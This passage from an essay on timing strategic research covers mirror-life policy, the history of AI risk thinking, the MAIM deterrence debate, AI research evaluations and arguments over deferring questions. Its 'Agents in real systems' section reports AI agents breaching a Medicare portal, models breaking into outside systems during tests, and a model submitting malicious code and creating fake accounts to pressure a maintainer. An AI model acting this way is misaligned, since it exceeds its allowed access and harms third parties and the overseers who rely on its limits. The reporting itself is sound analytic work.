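The warning spread quickly among scientists. In February 2025 dozens of people at the Asilomar anniversary meeting signed a statement against creating mirror life, and further meetings followed in Paris and Manchester. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium that year, and the US National Academies began a review. The US policy of July 2026 listed "creation of mirror organisms", in a footnote, among the work that the government will not fund. The policy came 19 months after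 the article and, by the article's estimate, at least eight years before anyone could create such organisms. But according to Huxiu, no government had banned mirror life by law.

Some scientists think the alarm is premature. Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist in Texas, compared the proposed limits to banning the transistor for fear of cybercrime decades later. Ting Zhu, whose laboratory in China makes mirror versions of biological molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that a mirror organism remains very distant and that restrictions could hold back useful research. The scientists who issued the warning also want most work on mirror molecules to continue. The two sides disagree about tools that would make mirror drugs cheaper but would also bring a mirror organism nearer.

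The evidence for the danger from mirror bacteria is indirect. It comes from experiments on separate molecules and from general knowledge of immunity and ecology, because scientists cannot test a mirror bacterium without building one. IFLScience quotes the biochemist Michael Kay, a co-author, as saying that there is not enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk. Most of the group began as sceptics, which makes their conclusion more credible, but all 38 worked on the same analysis, so their opinions are not independent.

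The case against building a mirror bacterium holds even if disaster is unlikely, however. Suppose the chance that one would escape and kill a tenth of humanity were only one in 1,000. The expected toll would be about 800,000 deaths, and nobody has proposed a use for mirror bacteria that would save nearly as many people. The case against research on mirror molecules is much weaker, because the benefits are larger and the danger is several steps away. Scientists can also study how those molecules affect immune cells without making anything that reproduces. They can therefore learn more about the risk before anyone is able to build the organism, whereas David Collingridge's dilemma assumes that people learn about a technology's harmful effects mainly by using it.

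So far, the limits on mirror life have required little sacrifice. A few scientists have given up a distant ambition, but no companies or patients depend on mirror bacteria. Mirror life is also easier to restrict than gene editing, because building it would take large sums of money and several major advances, so a lone scientist could hardly do it in secret. If the work becomes cheap, agreement among experts will not be enough to maintain the limits.

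### The four dates

For pathogen research:

- **First serious analysis:** the Fink report, released in October 2003.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which first met in 2005.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the publication of the work on the 1918 virus in October 2005, two years after the report. The H5N1 papers followed in 2012, more than eight years after it.
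- **First large harm or crisis:** none that investigators have firmly traced to this kind of research. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute.

For heritable gene editing:

- **First serious analysis:** *Splicing Life*, a report by a US presidential commission, in November 1982. The 2015 meetings were the first to deal with CRISPR.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which took up human gene therapy in the mid-1980s and declined to consider heritable changes. No permanent international group existed in 2018.
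- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** He's transfer of edited embryos to a woman's womb in 2018, more than 35 years after *Splicing Life* and just over two years after the first summit.
- **First large harm or crisis:** the announcement of November 2018. Any effect on the children's health may take decades to appear.

For mirror life:

- **First serious analysis:** December 2024. A few scientists had mentioned the danger earlier without examining it thoroughly.
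- **First permanent group of analysts:** arguably the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation that dates from about the same time and is still too new to call permanent.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** none yet. It would be the creation of a mirror organism.
- **First large harm or crisis:** none.

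## Strategic thinking about AI so far, 1951 to 2026

Warnings about advanced AI came even further ahead of the technology than the warning about mirror life did. In a 1951 talk, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage we should expect them to take control. The stakes here are that loss of control, attacks that AI makes easier, and the lasting power that a country or company might gain by building the most capable systems first. By 2025 a few hundred people worked full time on AI strategy and policy, and companies had already made several decisions that would be hard to undo.

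### The early warnings

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described draughts programs that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the people who wrote them. He argued that a machine could escape human control just by being faster than people, even if it was no cleverer. People might eventually work out what it was doing, but their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant".

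He also worried that machines would follow instructions that didn't match what people wanted. A bottle factory programmed to maximise production might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he realised he should stop it. Engineers would have to use war games to train a machine to fight a nuclear war, because enough experience of real war would probably wipe out humanity. If the scoring of the games differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country to win on points.

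In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, since designing machines is itself an intellectual task. The better machine could then design one better still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first machine to surpass people would be the last invention they needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

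For more than three decades after that, few people took the subject much further. AI programs kept disappointing their makers, and no machine could yet hold a proper conversation, so nobody could study how one might evade control. The early arguments were general, as David Collingridge's dilemma would predict, but they have held up well. Developers now worry about AI systems that earn high scores in training without doing what people wanted, which is the problem Wiener described with the war games. But Turing, Wiener and Good said little about what a government or a laboratory should do.

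### From two institutes to a field

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI. He initially wanted to build a superhuman AI, but within a few years he turned his attention to the dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to dominate the world, how a race would tempt developers to neglect safety, and whether they could collaborate instead. He wrote much less about commercial products with millions of users, which is how advanced AI arrived.

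Bostrom's book reached people who would make the decisions. Sam Altman and Elon Musk both recommended it, and in December 2015 they helped found OpenAI, which they presented as a safer way to develop AI. Some of its staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements about safety. Some of the people who took the danger seriously thus became competitors in the kind of race Bostrom had warned about. Frisch and Peierls's 1940 warning had likewise led Britain to start work on the atomic bomb.

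*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) is the most detailed count of the field. It lists organisations and estimates the full-time staff of each, for a total of about 1,100 people. Roughly 600 did technical safety research and 500 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. A similar count in 2022 found 400 people, including 100 in non-technical work.

Fewer than 500 people were working out strategy. By the list's categories, about 180 worked at research or forecasting organisations, 220 in governance and 80 in advocacy. The largest group was 50 people at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law.

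These numbers are all rough, because the compiler made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications. The list leaves out RAND and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which have both published work on AI and deterrence. One reader pointed out that the compiler had repeatedly revised past figures for technical researchers upwards, and suggested that the latest might be 50% to 100% too low. But the growth is probably real, since the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

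AI companies also seem to have few safety staff. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

### Decisions already taken

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. The company could have withdrawn it, but rivals had seen how many people wanted such a product and hurried to release their own. Bostrom had published his analysis of AI races eight years earlier, but there is little sign that it affected the decision to launch. Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, later said that the board had learned of the release from Twitter.

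Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI did ask expert forecasters how the launch might speed up the AI race, according to its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023). They expected that waiting another six months and publicising the model more quietly would reduce the effect. OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, with a livestreamed demonstration.

A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot take them back. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA model, and somebody leaked them within about a week. That July, Meta let almost anyone download the model's successor. More analysis preceded this decision than the release of ChatGPT. OpenAI had held back its full GPT-2 model for nine months in 2019 while it studied possible misuse, and Bostrom had published a paper on openness in AI in 2017. But the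 US Commerce Department did not publish its study of open weights until July 2024, a year after Meta's release. The department found too little evidence to justify restrictions and recommended that the government monitor the risks.

Data centres come closest to the costly, specialised projects that worried Collingridge. By November 2026 Anthropic alone had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The analysis behind such commitments was mainly technical and commercial. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found that language models improved predictably with more computing power, more data and larger models. Companies could therefore estimate how much better a larger model would be, but not how it would affect everyone else. Companies that have signed these contracts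 need revenue to pay for them, so they have a reason to oppose rules that would slow them down, much as the cost of the atomic bomb's factories became an argument in 1945 for using the bomb.

Strategists had more influence over who could buy the chips. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had recommended controls on such machines in 2020, and some of these analysts had since joined the government.

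In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the US government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result licensing in practice.

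Almost three years earlier, Markus Anderljung and colleagues had argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for safety checks before release, and possibly for licences. It is hard to tell whether officials used this work. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. A later president could revoke the order, so this is the easiest of these decisions to reverse.

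No broader federal regulation had become law by December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three plans from members of Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. Another bill would ban superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks). The main American safety rules in force came from states such as California, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

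### A doctrine for superintelligence

According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, no other body of strategic thought quite rivals the theory of nuclear deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang tried to adapt that theory to AI before anyone had built a superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then headed the data company Scale AI.

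Their argument begins with Good's intelligence explosion. If a country could hand all its AI research over to AI systems, it might advance so quickly that its rivals' nuclear weapons no longer protected them. The rivals would try to sabotage the project before it got that far, and that prospect would discourage any country from starting one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

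Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates the probability of each. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that the United States is ahead and that China makes the threats:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China makes attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
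3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying the three gives about 25%. The attacks could begin with hacking and escalate to covert sabotage of data centres, missile strikes or worse. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to discuss in advance which projects they would treat as threats, to leave their data centres open to disruption, and eventually to let each other verify what the computers are doing.

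Wildeford and Delaney object in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI has no clear equivalent of a missile launch. It improves in small steps, so a country could approach superintelligence without giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. They also doubt that threats of sabotage would be credible. The United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and China might consider that risk worse than American dominance. Even a successful attack might not stop the work, because the Americans could rebuild their data centres, move them underground or spread the computing over many sites.

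Another objection is that governments would struggle to see how far their rivals had got (AI Frontiers, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, 2025). American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters, but the Modern War Institute expects no similar evidence when somebody first runs a superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that critics are judging MAIM as a theory of retaliation, when it is about pre-emption. It therefore does not require a saboteur to survive a first strike, or the victim to know who was responsible. They propose fully automated AI research as a recognisable limit, and expect the step from there to superintelligence to take months or years. They argue that vague threats can also deter, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack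 on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response. They think a race to superintelligence would tempt countries to attack each other anyway, and that agreed limits would make those attacks less likely to get out of hand.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) does differ from nuclear deterrence in relying on pre-emption rather than retaliation, but that difference makes the doctrine more worrying. Cold War strategists tried to remove the incentive to attack first, whereas MAIM relies on each side being willing to attack first while unsure of the other's progress. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles, and a similar mistake about AI could start a war over a project that threatened nobody.

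As Hatz notes, *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping dangerous AI away from rogue actors. Leaving data centres and laboratories exposed conflicts with that goal, because weak security that lets China watch an American project would also help a thief steal the model.

Other strategists have proposed alternatives. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* looks for changes that would let MAIM meet the conditions for stable deterrence. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest making American AI and defences robust enough to avoid disaster whoever leads the race, without trying to win it or slow it down.

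So the debate has developed quickly and is ahead of the decision it is about. It is less certain that governments are using its ideas. In 2025 Wildeford and Delaney wrote that governments were not yet operating on MAIM's principles.

### What AI adds to analysis

If AI systems can do strategic work themselves, the number of human specialists matters much less. Several groups measured related abilities in 2026. OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

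Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested how well AI systems choose experiments. They gave eight open-ended AI research problems to models and to 24 experts, with at least two experts per problem. Each model or expert designed experiments and drew conclusions, and the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. They scored participants by the amount of computing needed to match the best expert's result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert, though with so few problems the plausible range was 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Improvement in the quality of their final results did not speed up similarly.

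In TasteVal, somebody else had already chosen the problem, and a score showed whether an experiment had helped. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) is the test closest to policy work. It compared AI systems with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had but mostly failed to choose better questions. The history of chlorofluorocarbons shows why this is a serious limitation for strategy.

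Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether models could anticipate where research was going. They gave six models the literature of four fields up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. This method avoids judging which ideas are good, but it rewards a model for agreeing with the majority, so a model that proposed studying mirror life in 2015 would have scored badly.

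When researchers do try to decide which ideas are good, they often disagree. In August 2026, Anthropic published a test made up of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, where the task is to pick the better proposal in each pair. At first, the researchers who rated the proposals agreed with each other about as often as they would have by chance. After they had discussed their ratings and Anthropic had kept only the more confident ones, it estimated that other researchers would agree with the answers 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same answer 60% of the time, or on about 55 pairs. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in 26.

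Forecasts are easier to score, because events eventually show whether they were right. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel of superforecasters, people with excellent records of prediction, still beat every AI model it had tested. The superforecasters had an error score of 0.081, where zero is perfect, against 0.101 for the best model. If the trend at the time continued, models would catch up around the end of 2026. A good forecaster can tell a government how likely a war is, but the government also needs to know how a policy it has not tried would change that likelihood.

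There still seems to be no established test of whether an AI system gives good strategic advice. Historical cases could supply test questions, but models' training data includes how those cases ended. Experts may also disagree on the right answer, even with hindsight. Scholars still argue, for example, about whether nuclear superiority helped the United States in the Cuban missile crisis.

In mathematics, people and computers can check the answers. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The following month, mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open problem in the subject. An error in a proof can be found within a day,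 but the hedging circle that Collingridge found in energy forecasts could make a wrong forecast look right for years. Developers can also train a model on thousands of mathematical problems with known solutions, but they don't have nearly as many strategic questions with known answers.

Correct answers may not be enough either. In September 2026 Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Understanding matters at least as much in government, because a strategy, unlike a theorem, can become wrong when circumstances change. An official who adopts an AI system's advice without understanding the reasons for it will not know when to abandon it.

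AI has probably already helped people do more of the strategic work that resembles science, such as searching the literature, designing studies and checking calculations. A specialist who knows which question to ask can now do far more in a week. There is much weaker evidence that AI can work out which question to ask, or choose between strategies that nobody can test.

### Agents in real systems

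AI agents began causing real incidents while this capacity was still developing. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident unacceptable.

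Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models internet access. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

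In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no harm.

The damage was small compared with NotPetya's, but people could now study real cases of AI agents exceeding their instructions instead of relying on thought experiments. Several of these accidents happened during tests meant to find out how dangerous the models were. Australian officials did not hear about the breach for three months. That delay resembles the late criticism Wiener warned about, although it had more to do with people than with the machine's speed.

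### The four dates

- **First serious analysis:** May 1960, when Wiener published his article. Turing's remarks of 1951 were brief. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* followed in 2014 and dealt much more fully with strategy.
- **First permanent group of analysts:** MIRI, which dates from 2000 and turned to the dangers of AI a few years later. Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024.
- **First hard-to-reverse decision:** the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, 62 years after Wiener's article and eight years after Bostrom's book. Developers had published the weights of weaker models earlier.
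- **First large harm or crisis:** none yet on the scale of the other cases. The intrusions of 2026 are the nearest thing to one, 66 years after Wiener's article and 12 years after Bostrom's book.

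## Arguments for and against leaving questions to later reasoning

The few hundred people who work on AI strategy can't answer every question, and many of them expect AI systems to help answer them eventually. They have to choose which questions to answer now. Researchers have argued about that choice since at least 2014, when AI was much weaker and many experts expected to have decades to prepare.

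### Nearsightedness

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered when people should work on dangers that could destroy humanity or its prospects. He described everyone as nearsighted about time, because the further off a problem is, the harder it is to see how likely it is, what form it will take and what would help. Someone who spent ten years making self-improving AI safer might find out afterwards that she should have waited, because another risk mattered more, a change in policy would have achieved more, or ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

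Ord also gave four reasons for acting early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. People who improve their skills early can use them for longer. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work later. And some research has what he called serial depth, meaning that each stage has to finish before the next can begin, so extra people can't make up for lost time. Ord was least sure of the last reason, because the business examples he knew involved delays of a couple of years at most.

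He guessed that research on a specific risk could be worth less than a tenth as much now as later, while an hour of recruiting or course setting could be worth ten times as much now as later. He recommended concentrating on this groundwork for the next decade and leaving most technical research until afterwards. He allowed for some early research to find out whether a risk was credible, or to give the subject enough academic standing to attract others.

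This advice depended on having time. In a survey that Ord cited, the experts' median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. He expected 25 to 35 years to pass before most of the risk arose, but OpenAI released ChatGPT eight years after he wrote. Ord also warned that a movement might change its values or collapse if it grew too fast, but he did not discuss another side effect of recruiting. Some of the people who took the early warnings seriously went on to found competing AI companies.

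### Hanson's case for waiting

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought even the groundwork could wait. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he asked his interviewers to imagine giving people in the year 1000 the job of dealing with nuclear war or social media addiction. He thought founding a field to study those problems so far ahead would have been absurd, and that people should build a field only shortly before they need it.

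Hanson developed the argument in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). People have usually learned to control a system by seeing in detail how it does particular tasks, which is impossible before the system exists. Money invested now will also pay for more analysis later. He expected AI to improve gradually, with many competing suppliers, so that people could deal with most problems as they appeared. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it.

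Hanson accepted one exception. If AI might arrive suddenly, in one place and too fast for anyone to respond, people could only prepare in advance. Even if the expected wait were 200 years, the chance of it arriving in any given year would be about half a percent, which he agreed was high enough to justify doing something. But he thought a sudden arrival unlikely, because most innovation comes in small steps.

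Hanson's argument about money is much stronger over a century than over a few years. At a real return of 3% a year, savings grow about 19-fold in 100 years but by only 16% in five. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was at least a century away, which looks far too long given what AI systems can already do. His argument about detail has held up better, but it now suggests that this is a good time to work on controlling AI agents, because researchers can study how today's agents exceed their instructions, which nobody could do in 2014.

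### How long a lead would last

Some people have suggested that developers should build more powerful AI first and sort out safety just before it reaches general intelligence. Ord took the history of atomic spying as evidence against this. Soviet agents obtained a summary of the MAUD Committee's report in September 1941, at about the time American scientists learned of its findings. By one Soviet estimate, they eventually collected 10,000 typewritten pages. Ord thought that even if a developer were as secretive as Los Alamos, rivals would obtain its key ideas within roughly two months to two years. They would then be so close behind that the developer would have almost no time to work on safety.

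Soviet spies supplied a very detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in October 1945, but the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949, because it still had to obtain uranium and build reactors. By contrast, rivals who stole the weights of an AI model could use the model as soon as they had enough computers. Ord's conclusion may therefore apply more strongly to AI than to the bomb, though he acknowledges that the Soviet Union had unusual help from communist sympathisers abroad.

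A developer that plans to leave safety research to its AI faces the same problem. It needs a period when the AI is good enough to help and no rival is about to overtake it, and that period may be short.

### Tests for what can wait

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argued against a broader form of deferral, the view that people only need to make sure superintelligent AI is aligned, meaning that it does what they intend, because it will then solve every other problem for them.

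MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to squeeze a century of technological progress into less than ten years, while people still think at their usual speed. If the past century had run ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted about 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, believed the American government would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had only 24 hours to decide.

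They agree that some work can wait. There is limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon do it far faster. But they think people should prepare now in three situations:

1. **The problem arrives before AI can help with it.** A small group might use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country. A later superintelligence could not restore the balance, because the group would control that too.
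2. **The opportunity to act closes early.** Countries are already setting precedents on autonomous weapons. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and company heads stay in office for years.
3. **Early work can change the help itself.** It might bring useful AI advice forward by a few months, make that advice more honest, or give more people access to it.

Some opportunities exist only while nobody knows who will win. Two countries racing to build superintelligence might both prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one has won, it has no reason to share. The history of space law supports this argument, since the superpowers readily gave up claims to the Moon in 1967 but stayed out of the Moon Agreement of 1979.

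These tests rule out very few subjects. MacAskill and Moorhouse name nanotechnology and techniques for altering human preferences as subjects that can mostly wait, though they still want a few people to develop expertise in them. Almost any other question has some aspect where waiting might close off options. The tests help researchers choose what to study within a subject, but they do little to help an understaffed field decide which subjects to drop.

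### A hundred times the capacity

Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar were stricter in *Which questions can't we punt*, published on 23 February 2026. "Punt" means postpone. They wanted strategists to assume that a question about the later stages of AI development should wait unless there was a particular reason to work on it now. They did not think it was enough for a subject to be important and little studied.

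They argue that there are more questions than today's strategists can answer, and that AI and wider public attention will eventually provide far more capacity to answer them. An extra piece of research done today may therefore be worth a hundredth as much or less, unless it helps before that capacity arrives or makes it arrive sooner. They define the early period as ending a month or two after the world's capacity for strategic research reaches 100 times its present level. They guess that this will take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from publication, that means around 2031, or between mid-2027 and early 2041.

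The exact threshold may matter less than it seems. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that once AI does as much research as people, its contribution would keep growing at least 25-fold a year. If AI's contribution to strategic thinking grew at that rate, total capacity would rise from twice today's level to 100 times today's level in about 17 months.

Vaintrob and her co-authors would keep working on five groups of questions:

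- how AI, the industry and human institutions will develop in the next few years;
- which dangers could arise before superintelligence, including AI that seeks power, coups and biological attacks;
- which early choices will be hard to reverse, and what position the world should be in when the early period ends;
- what people can influence now, such as which uses of AI arrive first;
- basic concepts, such as what sort of thing an AI system is.

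They include the last group partly because AI may learn to do research with existing concepts before it can devise good new ones. For later-stage subjects they suggest dividing the work roughly as follows:

| Subject | Postpone | Work on now |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents | Rules for weaker AI that could lead to something better |
| Safety | Plans that drop a superintelligence into a world otherwise like today's | Risks from early systems; AI that people can trust with harder tasks |
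| Coups | Direct defences against coups that only very strong AI makes possible | Nearer dangers; coalitions against later ones |
| Space | How to divide up galaxies | Concepts, coalitions and some preliminary study |
| Deals with AI | Which goals would lead a misaligned AI to accept a deal | Whether AI able to make deals will arrive before people want them |
| AI welfare | Exactly how companies should respond to what models report about themselves | When AI might deserve moral concern; which early decisions would last |
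| Acausal trade | Detailed arguments | Basic concepts; whether it could matter early |

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents that can't communicate, where each acts on its reasoning about what the other will do.

Vaintrob and her co-authors disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse about space governance. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by about 2027 and noted that the last one had lasted nearly 60 years. Both sides can be right, because space governance covers very different questions. Nobody will need to divide up galaxies soon, but companies already have an interest in the rules for mining the Moon, and agreement is likely to become harder as they invest more.

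Vaintrob and her co-authors also recommend doing a small amount of low-effort work on postponed questions, in case they are wrong about what can wait. The amount needed depends on how likely they are to be wrong.

### Ord's discount

Ord replied that the argument would work if strategists knew for certain which questions would receive 100 times as much work before anyone needed the answers. They don't know this, so he discounted the value of present work by the probability that later work will replace it.

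Call that probability *q*, and let *V* be the value of some present research if no extra work follows. If the extra work does follow, the research is worth at most about *V*/100. Its expected value is therefore:

(1 − *q*) × *V* + *q* × *V*/100 ≈ (1 − *q*) × *V*

If the chance *q* that AI will do the work in time is 0.5, research done now keeps about half its value, and if *q* is 0.9, it keeps about a tenth. Ord pointed out that the best project in one subject is often more than twice as good as the best in another, so halving its value need not change anyone's choice. He also thought it was hard to be more than 90% sure that AI would do the work in time. He favored treating a question's timing as one factor in choosing what to study, but not as enough to rule the question out.

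He then asked how a whole field should divide its effort, assuming logarithmic returns, which means that each doubling of the work on a subject adds the same benefit. The answer takes four steps:

1. If a subject has importance *w* and has received *x* units of work, the next unit adds *w*/*x*.
2. Allowing for the chance that later work will replace it, the next unit adds about *w*(1 − *q*)/*x*.
3. In the best division of effort, this figure is the same for every subject. Otherwise the field could gain by moving somebody from a subject with a lower figure to one with a higher figure.
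4. So *x* must be proportional to *w*(1 − *q*), or importance multiplied by the chance that nobody does the work later.

Suppose a field studies two equally important questions, one that cannot wait and one with *q* = 0.9. The later question should get one eleventh of the effort. If it is five times as important, it should get a third. This is far more than a quick first look, and it means that how neglected a question is still matters, which Vaintrob and her co-authors had played down. If a later-stage subject has less than its share of researchers, the next person should join it, even after the discount.

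Ord acknowledged that he had considered only two extremes, overwhelming help from AI or almost none. The logarithmic assumption also covers cases in between. If later work multiplied the total by ten, present research would still keep about a tenth of its value.

### Cotton-Barratt's answers

Cotton-Barratt accepted the mathematics but doubted that a discount was the right way to think about the problem. He argued that if present work on a later question matters only when AI help fails to arrive, researchers should design the work for that situation, for example by writing a short guide that a hurried official could follow without an AI adviser. Ord agreed that this was technically correct, but thought it was fairly easy to do within a project and harder when choosing between projects.

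Cotton-Barratt also asked whether today's strategists have more influence over a future with timely AI help or one without it. He expected the future without it to go much worse, but that does not show whether strategists could do more to improve it. If they had five times as much influence over that future as over the other, present work with *q* = 0.9 would keep about half its value instead of a tenth. If they had a fifth as much, it would keep only a few per cent. Cotton-Barratt was unsure which was closer to the truth. He added that people might be able to make timely help more likely, and Ord agreed that this could be important.

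Their main disagreement was about how high *q* can be. Cotton-Barratt expected people to build AI tools for strategy because such tools are an obvious thing to want. He thought that once something useful has become very easy, the chance that somebody will do it can exceed 90%. He used the history of space strategy as an analogy. He treated timely AI help as the normal case and asked what might prevent it, while Ord treated it as one possibility among several.

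When *q* is close to 1, small differences in it matter a lot. Present research keeps about 11% of its value at *q* = 0.9 but only 2% at 0.99. The two men could therefore both be confident that AI will help and still disagree fivefold about how much work to do now. Cotton-Barratt proposed committing only part of the field's effort to his view.

### Three ways for later work to fail

Later work can replace ours only if it meets all three conditions for improving a decision: timing, the right question and uptake. We can therefore write *q* as the product of three probabilities, each assuming that the previous conditions hold. Neither Ord nor Cotton-Barratt breaks it down in this way, and the numbers here are only illustrative. Suppose the chances are 90% for timing, 70% for finding the right question and 60% for uptake:

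*q* = 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.38

Present work keeps 62% of its value when all three conditions are taken into account. Considering only timing would put *q* at 0.9 and lead to the conclusion that present work keeps 10%. The table shows how the result changes if one condition becomes certain and the others stay the same.

| Condition made certain | *q* | Value that present work keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 62% |
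| Timing | 0.42 | 58% |
| Right question | 0.54 | 46% |
| Uptake | 0.63 | 37% |

Uptake matters most in this example because it is the weakest condition. Faster AI analysis mainly improves timing, where there is least to gain. For *q* to reach 0.9, the three chances would have to be about 97% each.

However, officials who ignore later analysis might ignore today's as well, and present work gains nothing from later failures that it would share. If the same officials would ignore both, we should consider only the cases in which they would listen. Later work succeeds in 63% of those, so present work keeps 37% of its value rather than 62%. But officials may also ignore an analysis because it arrives too late for anyone to persuade them, as the Franck report did in June 1945. Starting earlier helps in such cases, and one of Ord's reasons for doubting that *q* could exceed 0.9 was that ideas need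 time to spread.

### Preparation that takes years

Strategy is almost entirely thinking, so AI could speed it up a great deal. But one reader of *Which questions can't we punt* pointed out that many preparations need more than thinking. A network to detect new diseases needs equipment and trained staff, and a coalition needs time for its members to build trust.

When a defence takes years to build, the analysis behind it has to be done earlier. Suppose a danger will arrive in seven years, a defence takes four years to build and good AI advice is five years away. Building would have to start within three years, two years before the advice arrived. A strategist who compared only the dates of the advice and the danger would wrongly conclude that the question could wait.

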